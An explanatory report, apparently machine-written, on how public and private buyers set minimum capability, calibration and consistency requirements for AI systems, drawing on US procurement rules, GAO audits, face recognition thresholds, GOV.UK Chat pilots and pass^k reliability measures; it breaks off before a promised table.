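# Setting minimum capability and reliability requirements when buying AI systems

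## What organizations buy, and why minimum requirements are hard to write

Public agencies, banks, insurers and hospitals buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from outside companies to read claims, draft letters, search records and answer customers. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Buyers must decide how well a system has to perform. A minimum requirement is the level of performance below which a buyer will reject an AI system or stop using one it already has.

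A buyer of generators can specify the required output in kilowatts and send an engineer to check it. Requirements are harder to write for language models, the systems that produce text in answer to a request, partly because it is often unclear which thing the number should describe. The buyer has to settle that before deciding how to measure it.

### Model, product, subscription, service

Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot that answers claimants' questions about eligibility, payments and deadlines. The chatbot is a product built on a model, the trained network that turns a question into text, which a developer makes and updates. The product combines the model with a search over the agency's handbooks, standing instructions about tone and scope, and filters that block some kinds of answer. Developers also sell their products in tiers, with a consumer tier for individuals and an enterprise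 tier for organizations. The tiers can differ in their underlying model, usage limits, data handling and administrator controls. The agency may instead have no contract with the developer and buy from an integrator, a company that sells a product built on another company's model and often also runs it and loads new handbooks when the rules change.

Suppose a claimant asks how much she can earn before her payment stops, and the chatbot gives last year's limit. The model may have misread the right page, the search may have found an old page, the integrator may never have loaded the new one, or the agency may have used up its monthly allowance and been switched to a weaker model. A minimum score for the model on a published reading test would guard, at best, against the first of these. A requirement on the answers claimants receive would cover all four, but it wouldn't show which one occurred,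 so the agency also needs one party to be responsible for finding the fault. The agency may also want narrower requirements, such as a named model version, a subscription tier with a guaranteed allowance, and a limit of two working days to load a changed rule.

The buyer's place in the supply chain limits which of these it can check. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, notes in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) that agencies commonly get language models through resellers, integrators and platform operators. How much they can learn about the model then depends on how far the developer will cooperate through the middleman. An integrator can promise a level of performance for its own service but may be unable to show how the developer tested the underlying model.

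Most of the federal contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that results depended more on the quality of the vendor's service than on the quality of the algorithms. GAO did not measure this, but the officials' judgement is a reason to write the main requirement for the service as a whole.

Sometimes nobody writes a minimum requirement. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, acquired software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a customer-support chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Because GSA had not defined a need for the chatbot, officials had no standard to judge it against.

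### Capability, reliability, calibration

Capability is how well a system can do a given task, and buyers usually express it as the share of test cases the system gets right. Reliability is how consistently it performs across repeated runs, varied inputs and time. Two systems can be equally capable but differ in reliability. For example, two chatbots might each answer 90 percent of benefits questions correctly. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, such as those from self-employed claimants, while the other can fail on any question about one time in ten. An agency could use the first chatbot and route self-employed claimants to a person, but it couldn't work around the second chatbot's errors this way because it wouldn't know which answers to distrust.

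Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the answers it marks as 80 percent certain should be correct. A mediocre chatbot can still be useful if it is well calibrated, because staff know when to check its answers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare models. Benchmark scores are the first numbers a buyer sees. They normally measure how well a model performs on someone else's tasks, but the benefits agency is buying a product to use on its own tasks.

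How much a buyer should demand of an AI system depends on the consequences of its output, and US policy calls the most consequential uses "high-impact". OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies the term when an agency relies on AI output as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is the principal basis for deciding who can apply for, receive or keep critical federal benefits. If caseworkers simply adopt a chatbot's reading of a claimant's eligibility, the chatbot is presumed high-impact. If it only explains the rules to the public, its status is less clear, because no official has decided anything, but a claimant who reads that she does not qualify may never apply.

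Agencies must test a system labeled high-impact before deploying it, complete an impact assessment, and continue to monitor it. They must also have a plan to stop using the system if it is not performing "at an appropriate level". OMB does not give a number for that level, so each agency has to set its own.

### Why a software specification falls short

An ordinary software specification lists functions, and a tester checks each one. For example, the program may have to return the correct retirement age for a given date of birth. It will return the same answer every time unless someone changes the code or the settings.

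A language model typically chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. Passing a test once therefore proves little. Correctness is also a matter of degree. The chatbot may give the right earnings limit but leave out an exception that applies to the claimant, or get everything right in language she cannot follow. Two experienced benefits officers may grade the same answer differently. The specification therefore has to include a grading scale and name the graders, which a specification for a payroll program does not need to do.

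The vendor can also change the model during the contract. OMB's M-25-21 uses the term "significant modification" for a change to an AI application or its context that alters its impact so much that earlier evaluations would mislead the people who rely on them. GAO also warns of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time, and says continual assessment is needed because the statutory definition of AI describes systems that learn from experience. That reason applies less well to commercial language models, which do not ordinarily retrain themselves on each conversation. Their behaviour changes when the developer releases a new version or someone edits the instructions or the handbooks. Their accuracy can also fall without any of these changes, for example when claimants start asking about a new programme.

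The performance of older kinds of AI also depends on the cases they are given. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an image-analysis system to assess building damage from aerial photographs after disasters. Its officials told GAO that the model had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwelling, and they expected accuracy problems in regions unlike those in its training imagery. An accuracy figure for such a system is of little use without a description of the places and buildings it was measured on.

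Slow procurement makes all this worse. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said that a contract under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award. A specification that names the best model available when drafting begins will describe an outdated one by the time the contract is signed.

### Buying by results

Public buyers had a partial answer to this problem long before language models. In performance-based buying, the buyer states the outcomes it wants and how it will measure them, and leaves the method to the vendor. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government contracts, *37.602 Performance work statement* requires agencies to describe the work by its required results, as far as practicable, and to set measurable standards for judging it. *Subpart 37.6* also requires the contract to include the method of assessment and, where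 appropriate, incentives tied to the standards. An agency can write the performance work statement itself, or issue a shorter statement of objectives and let each bidder propose a performance work statement.

For the chatbot, the statement would not prescribe a model or a search technique. It might require that benefits officers judge at least 95 of every 100 sampled answers correct and complete, and that no more than one in 100 contain an error that could cost a claimant money or a deadline. (The figures are only for illustration.)

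A companion document, the quality assurance surveillance plan, describes how the buyer will check the work. According to FAR's *46.401 General*, the plan should list all the work that needs monitoring and how to monitor it, and agencies should draft it alongside the description of the work. Here it would state how many conversations officers read each month, how they pick them, and what happens when two officers disagree. Under FAR's *37.604 Quality assurance surveillance plans*, the government can write the plan itself or require bidders to propose one for it to consider.

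This is the codified text, but an overhaul of the FAR began in April 2025, and GAO reports that agencies have largely moved to interim wording while formal rulemaking continues. The technique still has official support. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) strongly encourages agencies to use it for AI, on the grounds that stated outcomes let them assess vendors' claims before award and monitor performance afterwards.

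Buying by results suits a technology whose methods change every few months, but the results can be hard to measure. The benefits agency wants eligible people to get the right payment on time. Graded answers are only a proxy for that, and the chatbot's logs don't show when a claimant gave up after a wrong answer. OMB addresses this problem where money is involved by requiring agencies, before they offer incentives, to consider whether their metrics are correctly tied to the outcomes they want and can adequately measure how the system performs at baseline. Letting bidders propose the surveillance plan helps an agency that lacks the expertise to write one, but that lack of expertise also makes it harder for the agency to notice when a bidder has proposed measures its own product will pass.

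### What auditors found in thirteen purchases

GAO's April 2026 report details how federal agencies have coped with this. The auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials at those four agencies and the Department of Commerce. They chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, and the findings do not generalize to federal purchases as a whole. Only four of the systems are generative AI; the rest perform tasks such as matching faces, detecting seizures or flagging anomalies on networks.

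Officials at all five agencies described trouble with defining requirements and with testing. The individual cases are more informative than this agreement, which is a little weaker than it sounds because GAO picked out the difficulties that a majority of the agencies had raised, grouped them, and then confirmed each group with all five.

Maven, a military program that analyses imagery to pick out potential targets for people to assess, began without well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs it, told GAO that they then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They now write metrics and model performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts, and they have given several vendors small contracts as a trial before committing to larger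 ones.

VA officials working on Automated Decision Support, a system that helps assess veterans' benefits claims, struggled to establish effective evaluation factors, the criteria an agency uses to rank competing bids. They attributed this to the team's limited technical knowledge. An agency in that position may know that it needs a measurable standard but not which one would separate good bids from poor ones.

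FEMA acquired a generative AI system that helped communities write plans for reducing damage from natural hazards. A new contract would have taken too long to meet key deadlines, so officials used an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the system after award to improve it. FEMA has since retired the system, but GAO does not give a reason.

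Officials at Maven and FEMA knowingly went without a requirement in order to move quickly. Speed is the serious argument against insisting on full requirements from the start, and GAO does not dismiss it. GAO notes that planning a purchase around defined needs can take a long time and slow adoption, that buying what vendors offer brings upgrades sooner, and that it is too early to tell which approaches work best. Maven's officials did favor one approach after trying the fast route, but Maven is a single program.

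Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet, because the services are so varied and complex. While a buyer of fire doors can cite a standard test and ask for the certificate, a buyer of chatbots has to choose or build the test. This is feasible, at least for a large buyer. GSA runs a battery of tests on the leading models behind USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

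Smaller buyers would benefit from using that work, but few can. GAO studied AI purchases at four agencies and found that none systematically recorded what it had learned. VA dropped a tool that scanned veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking because it concluded that the tool did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. VA did not record the lessons, although it has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons.

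### The US rules in order

The newest contract in GAO's sample predates most of the policy that now governs such purchases. In September 2024, OMB issued the first of these policies, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), directing agencies to include AI risk management in their purchase planning. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which promotes competition among vendors and performance-based purchasing, and directs agencies to test proposed systems before award as far as practicable. In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, which requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and requires agencies to request certain documents from vendors. The latest policy is a GSA contract clause, effective October 19, 2026, which covers purchases of language models, chatbots and agents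 that handle government data, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause also requires contractors to give notice of changes that materially degrade performance, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

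## Working out how capable the system must be

US policy leaves each agency to set its own level of performance, so the benefits agency needs a way to set a numerical requirement for a given task. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a purchase other than the public chatbot. Suppose the agency also wants a system that reads a claim with its supporting documents and drafts a decision, which a caseworker checks before it goes out. People currently do the whole job. The agency needs to work out how often the drafts can be wrong before the purchase leaves everyone worse off.

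### From the task to a number

The agency starts by listing the errors. A draft can refuse someone who is eligible, get the amount wrong, or ask for a document the claimant has already sent. These differ so much in their consequences that a plain count of errors means little, so the agency prices each one, including the cost of appeals and rework and the claimant's own loss. Say that 70 percent of present errors are needless document requests at $40 each, 20 percent are wrong amounts at $360, and 10 percent are wrong refusals at $3,000. The average error then costs $400, and three quarters of that comes from the wrong refusals. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

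Next the agency measures how well people do the task now. Appeals are a poor guide, because many claimants never appeal and hardly anyone appeals an overpayment. It is better to have experienced officers decide a sample of closed cases again without seeing the original decisions. If they find 15 errors in 500 cases, the estimated human error rate is 3 percent, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.9 percent.

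The hardest quantity to estimate is the share of AI errors that a reviewer will catch. It depends on the caseworkers' time, screens and habits at least as much as on the AI system. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) warns that human oversight can be present on paper but unusable in practice, for example because of a poor interface or too little staff time. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. The agency can measure the catch rate by adding drafts with known errors to the caseworkers' ordinary queue and counting how many of those errors they correct.

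With these estimates the agency can work out a ceiling. If handling a case by hand costs h, and people get a share e of cases wrong at an average cost of L, the expected cost of a case is h + e·L. With the new system the agency pays a for the AI and r for the review. If the AI gets a share x of cases wrong and the reviewer catches a share d of those errors, the errors that slip through cost (1 − d)·x·L per case. The purchase at least breaks even when

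a + r + (1 − d)·x·L ≤ h + e·L

Solving for x gives the highest tolerable AI error rate:

x = (h − a − r + e·L) / ((1 − d)·L)

Suppose a case costs $12 to process by hand, $0.50 to run through the AI and $4 to review. People make errors in 3 percent of cases and each error costs $400, so human errors add an average of $12 per case. The top of the fraction is then 12 − 0.50 − 4 + 12, or $19.50. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the AI's errors, the bottom is 40 percent of $400, or $160, and the ceiling on the AI's error rate is about 12 percent. If they catch only 20 percent, the bottom is $320 and the ceiling is about 6 percent.

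| Arrangement | Highest tolerable AI error rate | Errors that reach claimants at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI, reviewer catches 60% | 12.2% | 4.9% |
| AI, reviewer catches 20% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| AI, no review | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| People alone | – | 3.0% |

A reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors barely raises the ceiling above what it would be with no reviewer. Review pays for itself only if the loss it prevents per case, d·x·L, is greater than its cost, r. If review costs $4 a case, the reviewer has to catch at least 17 percent of the AI's errors when the AI is wrong 6 percent of the time, and at least half when it is wrong 2 percent of the time. So review gets harder to justify on cost as the system improves, and reviewers who rarely see an error may also stop looking for one.

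The agency gains nothing from a system that only just meets the 12 percent ceiling, so the requirement should be stricter, by an amount that reflects the uncertainty in the estimates. If the true human error rate is 1.7 percent, the ceiling falls to 9 percent, and if reviewers also catch only half the errors, it falls to 7 percent. A cautious agency would set the requirement at 7 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the AI's errors cost as much on average as people's errors. If 20 percent of the AI's errors were wrong refusals instead of 10 percent, and 60 percent were needless document requests, its average error would cost $696. The ceiling would then fall from 12 percent to 7 percent, even with the original estimates for people and reviewers. Separate limits for the worst errors are therefore safer than a single overall rate.

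### What the calculation leaves out

The right-hand column of the table shows that, at the ceiling, about 49 in every 1,000 claimants receive a wrong decision if someone reviews the drafts, compared with 30 when people do all the work. The agency saves $7.50 a case in handling costs, and the extra errors cost exactly that much. But the agency keeps the savings, while claimants bear much of the cost of the errors. Adding the two together treats a dollar the agency saves as making up for a dollar a claimant loses, and a claimant who goes without rent money would reasonably object to that.

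An agency that accepts the objection can add a second condition, that no more errors reach claimants than before. The AI error rate must then be no higher than e / (1 − d), which is 7.5 percent if reviewers catch 60 percent of errors and 3.75 percent if they catch 20 percent. The cost formula approaches this limit as errors become more expensive, because the savings in handling become negligible by comparison. The two limits differ most when errors cost fairly little and staff time is expensive.

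Legal duties have to be pass-or-fail conditions, separate from the calculation of costs and savings. If the law requires an official to consider each claim individually, or forbids errors that fall more heavily on one group, no saving makes up for a breach.

Correcting the errors that reviewers catch also costs money. If each correction costs c, the bottom of the fraction becomes (1 − d)·L + d·c. When a caseworker redoes the case for $12, the ceiling drops only from 12.2 to 11.7 percent. If the average error cost $40 instead of $400, the same correction cost would lower the ceiling from 54 to 38 percent.

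A model can also repeat the same error across many cases, which an average can hide. If it misapplies a rule, it can wrong every claimant in the same position until somebody notices, whereas a caseworker who misunderstands the rule gets only their own cases wrong.

### Four ways to state the minimum

The result of this work is a score on the buyer's own task, which is the most direct form a minimum can take. An example is "no more than 7 percent of drafts wrong, as judged by our officers on our claims". Such a minimum requires the buyer to collect and grade cases, and a figure that was demanding when the buyer set it may be easy for every bidder a year later. Abbasi and colleagues separate mandatory requirements, which every bid must meet, from evaluation criteria, which rank the bids that do. A buyer can keep the 7 percent limit as a mandatory requirement and give credit for beating it.

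Parity with a human baseline is easier to defend in public, because most people accept that a machine should do no worse than the official it replaces. But parity also permits whatever is wrong with present practice, including a high error rate. The comparison has to include the whole service because, as Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* points out, the service around a model can be less dependable even when the model beats people on the chosen test. For example, a caseworker who is unsure can telephone the claimant, and a test on closed files would not measure the effect of losing that call.

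Other buyers set the minimum relative to the best model available. South Korea did this in 2025 when it invited teams to develop a national language model, although it was paying for development rather than buying a finished product. The American Ceramic Society Bulletin's *AI with national nuances* reports that the government aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models. AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT* says that these were models released within the previous six months, and that repeated evaluations were to reduce up to five teams to two. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five consortia to share 200 billion won in support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

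A relative target like this rises as the technology improves, so nobody has to revise it. But a model that reaches 95 percent of the best score can still make many more errors than the best model. If the best model gets 90 percent of a test right, the target is 85.5 percent, which allows 14.5 errors per hundred questions instead of 10. If the best model gets 98 percent right, the target is 93.1 percent, which allows more than three times as many errors. A buyer who wants a model close to the best should state the allowed gap in errors. The target also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for the job, or whether a much cheaper one would be.

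The US Treasury has tried to define the leading group by fixed scores. Its *Request for Information (RFI) for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Access Services* (2026), issued in February 2026 as market research with no commitment to buy, sought industry's views on contracting directly with "frontier AI companies". The notice described a frontier company as one whose performance is at or near the state of the art on recognized benchmarks. Its examples were scores above 75 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and above 65 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 86 and 67 percent on these tests when it was released in March 2023, so a model nearly three years old would have met the Treasury's examples of near state-of-the-art performance.

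The rest of the Treasury's plan does more to keep it supplied with good models. The Treasury preferred to contract directly with developers rather than through resellers, expected the contracts to run for a year with up to four optional years, and intended to refresh its list of vendors periodically, perhaps annually. It also asked companies how they announce material changes to a model and how much notice they give before retiring one.

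### New models or tested ones

Under a recency requirement, the buyer specifies the newest model instead of a score. The clearest example is the January 9, 2026 AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself. In it, the Secretary of War directed the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release". The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. The office also had 90 days to set benchmarks for the other primary criterion, "model objectivity".

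The department had reason to complain about delay. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work. That is a long time in this market, and staff whose approved tool is that far behind have a reason to use something else. The memo argues that military AI is a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A benefits agency isn't in a race, but its claimants still lose something when it keeps a worse model than it could have.

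The case against is that a test result applies only to the version tested. A new model may be better on average but worse at the agency's claims, or it may make kinds of errors that caseworkers haven't learned to spot, which would lower the catch rate. The 30 days leave little time to find out. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, reports that all three military services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. The memo created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute, but Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise and isn't a standing process for approving models.

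Courtney also found that each service's test authority sets its own thresholds for sufficient evidence, including sample sizes, so one service need not accept another's approval even for an equivalent use. Congress has asked for a more uniform approach in the defense authorization act for 2026, which requires a cross-functional team, to be formed by June 2026, to develop an assessment framework that includes performance standards for AI models.

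Rough cost estimates make the two risks easier to compare. Suppose the benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a month with a model that is wrong 6 percent of the time, and reviewers catch 60 percent of its errors, so 240 wrong decisions get through. A new version that halves the error rate would prevent 120 wrong decisions a month, worth $48,000 at $400 each. A new version that doubles the error rate would add 240, worth $96,000 a month. A month of testing is therefore a sensible precaution unless the agency is fairly sure the new version is better. Six months of testing is hard to justify, because it would cost $288,000 in avoidable errors if the new version was better.

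So the dispute is mostly about how long a test takes. A buyer that can rerun its own test in two weeks has little need to choose between a recent model and a stable one. It can require the vendor to offer each new model within 30 days and switch only when the model passes. The memo requires program managers to insist on modular systems, in which another company can replace a component, and this would make switching easier. A buyer without a repeatable test has to choose between the old model's known errors and the new model's unknown ones, and the vendor may eventually retire the old model anyway. Contract terms on updates can delay that choice, but the buyer will still need a test.

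### Why one general score is not enough

All four forms can go wrong if the buyer applies them to a general measure of ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives evidence of this from its own staff's use of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. The company estimated that between August 1 and October 18 its agents succeeded without human help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code that runs models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's estimated success rate for work that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

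The agents would succeed about 52 percent of the time for a buyer with equal amounts of both kinds of work, but only about 30 percent of the time for one whose work was nine tenths serving code. Neither buyer could learn its own rate from the 46 percent figure, although the buyer, the vendor and the expert users are all the same company here.

The figures are a limited guide to capability because they are estimates based on tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed what they assigned between March and October. Some of the difference between 79 and 25 percent may come from harder assignments rather than the type of work. This makes little difference to a buyer, since its own staff will also hand over a particular mix of tasks, and their success rate will depend on that mix.

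For the claims system, the agency could likewise set a separate minimum for each kind of claim that differs in difficulty or consequences, and use an overall score only as a summary. It might find the system good enough for childcare claims and decide not to use it for disability claims.

### Face recognition

Buyers of face recognition have specified numerical limits for years, and their experience shows that such limits are useful but easy to get wrong. The software compares two images and produces a similarity score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the images count as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above that threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones, so a system can meet a requirement that limits only one of these error rates while doing terribly on the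 other.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines, which govern how people log in to US government services, require a biometric system to falsely match no more than one in 10,000 comparisons. The 2017 edition allowed one in 1,000. At login, the system compares the user only with the person they claim to be, so an impostor picked at random would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of matching.

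The same rate of one false match in 10,000 comparisons would be useless for police running live face recognition on a street. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, the software compares every passer-by with everyone on the list, so it would produce on average one false match for each innocent person who walked past. The buyer has to start from the number of false alerts it can tolerate in a day and work back to the software's setting.

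The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police (*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, 2023). At a similarity setting of 0.6, the system raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000, and for one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. It recognized 89 percent of the people on the list who walked past. In a crowd of 60,000 that includes 20 wanted people, the longer list would give about 18 correct alerts and 10 false ones. If the crowd included only two wanted people, most of the alerts would be false, even though the system's error rates would be the same.

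The laboratory also found that false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people at lower settings, but it found no statistically significant difference at 0.6 and above. A contract that specified only the software and let the officers on duty choose the setting would not have secured that result.

Operators have reasons to change the match threshold. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British police leaders had raised the threshold on a different tool, which searches a national database of custody photographs, after learning that its errors were biased. They had reversed the change the following month because forces complained of fewer investigative leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. Investigators notice immediately when they lose leads, but a person who is wrongly matched has no say in the threshold. A minimum requirement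 for such a system therefore needs to cover the threshold and name who may change it.

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's GOV.UK Chat is similar to the chatbot the benefits agency wants. It uses the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website, to answer questions, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) built it on a commercial model. GDS first tested it with hundreds of invited users in late 2023 and published the results in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Nearly 70 percent found the answers useful and just under 65 percent were satisfied. But the answers fell short of "the highest level of accuracy demanded for a site like GOV.UK", according to GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), and GDS kept testing.

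The Government Digital Service's (GDS) *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the two public pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a phone app over four weeks. Accuracy had risen from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark to 90 percent across all topics. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models, which gives some support for choosing newer models. GDS also found that the latest frontier models were slower than earlier ones, but it put accuracy first and accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds after checking that users could tolerate it.

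The 90 percent depends on a strict definition. Subject experts and automated tools rate an answer accurate only if it meets every standard that applies to published guidance. Many of the failures are answers that address only part of the question. The same system would score higher under a looser definition, so another buyer can't copy the 90 percent without also copying the grading rules.

The system answers only 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, about 79 percent of those questions get an accurate answer. A buyer needs both the answer rate and the accuracy rate, because a vendor can usually improve one by making the other worse.

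User satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy throughout. In the app pilot, 64 percent of users were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023, although measured accuracy had improved greatly. The comparison is rough because the app study collected only 45 survey responses and the product had changed in other ways. Still, most people who ask a chatbot about childcare support don't know the answer, so they can't be expected to judge whether the response is correct. An agency that set its minimum as "65 percent of users find it useful" could have accepted the 2023 version.

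The Government Digital Service made the system available to all users of the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on May 14. In the weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If the pilot's rates applied to all of those questions, about 1,300 answers fell short of the standard, many because they were incomplete. No official checks an answer before the user reads it. That is left to users, who get links to the source pages and a warning to check them, so the share of faulty answers caught depends on how many people follow the links.

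Whether 90 percent was enough depends on where people would otherwise have gone for answers. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that the system does better on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants, which is a fair baseline for people who would otherwise ask one of those. Others would have telephoned a department, but GDS's account of the pilots gives no error rate for call-centre staff, so nobody can say whether these people are better or worse informed than before. GDS explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that automated monitoring now flags possible quality and safety problems for people to review. In August, GDS was still describing the tool as "experimental" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

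### Guidance outside the United States

The main foreign guidance does not set a required score either. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK cross-government framework, applies to systems that departments buy as well as those they build. The minimum baseline it aims to establish is a set of testing and evaluation activities, which departments adapt to their own services and technical maturity. A department that completed all of them would still have to decide whether a score of 90 percent was good enough.

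Canada comes closest to a graduated scale. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The levels determine how much scrutiny and human involvement a system gets, but none specifies an error rate. The cost formula suggests that a human decision-maker allows the agency to tolerate a weaker system only to the extent that the person catches its errors. A rule that requires a person without measuring how many errors that person catches may therefore achieve very little.

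Australia and Japan both published government guidance on AI in 2025 that leaves each agency to decide how well a system must perform to pass. The technical standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency covers a system from design to retirement, including testing. The guideline from Japan's Digital Agency covers buying and using generative AI. It includes check sheets for procurement and contracts, and provides for a chief AI officer in each ministry to oversee the work.

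IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, deals specifically with how governments buy AI and automated decision systems. It covers defining the problem, evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. Defining the problem first is useful because many of the difficulties that GAO's auditors recorded began with a need that nobody had written down. But this too is a process standard, so compliance with it is not evidence that a vendor's product is accurate.

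There is good reason for this reticence, because a single figure for all government chatbots would be too strict for one that gives office opening hours and too lax for one that tells people whether they qualify for support. The US login rule can specify one in 10,000 because every login system does the same narrow job, two photographs either show the same person or do not, and laboratories agree on how to count the errors. Answering questions about benefits meets none of these conditions. A regulator could set numbers for particular tasks that many agencies share, such as reading a standard form, if agencies first pooled their test cases and error costs. Until they do, each buyer has to estimate for itself what an error costs and how many errors its reviewers catch.

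## Requiring consistent results

The benefits agency's limit of 7 percent wrong drafts applies to the average over many claims, so a system could meet it and still refuse a claim on Tuesday that it would have approved on Monday.

A model's average score can hold steady while its individual results change a great deal. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, put one model through the same 32 test situations five times. The model's overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94, but it passed just 15 of the situations every time. It failed one every time and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports something similar for several models. Depending on the model, results varied on 18 to 46 percent of 50 repeated tasks, but the average over all tasks hardly changed because gains and losses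 cancelled out.

A buyer needs separate requirements for consistency across repeated runs, consistency across reworded inputs, the severity of failures, and uptime and response time, because a system can do well on any of these and badly on the rest.

### Passing once and passing every time

Two measures describe repeated runs of the same case. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the one working program among several attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k for work in which the customer gets only one attempt. In their simulated customer-service test, *τ-bench* (2024), GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of retail tasks in a single run but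 only about 25 percent in every one of eight runs.

If a tester runs a case n times and c runs succeed, the estimates for that case are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester then averages over all cases. Suppose the claims system gets one claim right in six runs out of eight. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain two successes and only one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 54 percent and pass@2 is 96 percent.

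Pass@k is little use to the benefits agency, because nobody knows in advance which of five drafts is the right one. A system that writes to live records also can't simply try again. The ordinary single-run rate still measures the share of claimants who will get a correct draft. Pass^k also shows whether people in the same position will get the same decision, which matters when the agency has to defend its decisions on appeal. A requirement might read: "On at least 85 of 100 test claims, each run eight times, all eight drafts must reach the correct decision."

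### What independence predicts, and what happens

If each run independently has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.95^8, or 66 percent. The same multiplication applies to the steps of a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish 20 steps without an error 82 percent of the time.

Real runs of the same case are not independent, because some cases are easy for a model and others are too hard for it. With an average success rate of 95 percent, pass^8 could range from 66 percent, if every case has the same chance of success, to 95 percent, if the system always succeeds on 95 percent of cases and never on the rest. A buyer therefore has to measure pass^k rather than calculate it from the average.

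In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) show that models with similar averages can differ widely in consistency. They gave eleven models 45 tasks that junior auditors do, such as checking recorded sales against invoices, and ran each task eight times. A run passed only if it met every criterion the grader checked. The table gives percentages for five of the models. The fourth column is the single-run rate raised to the eighth power.

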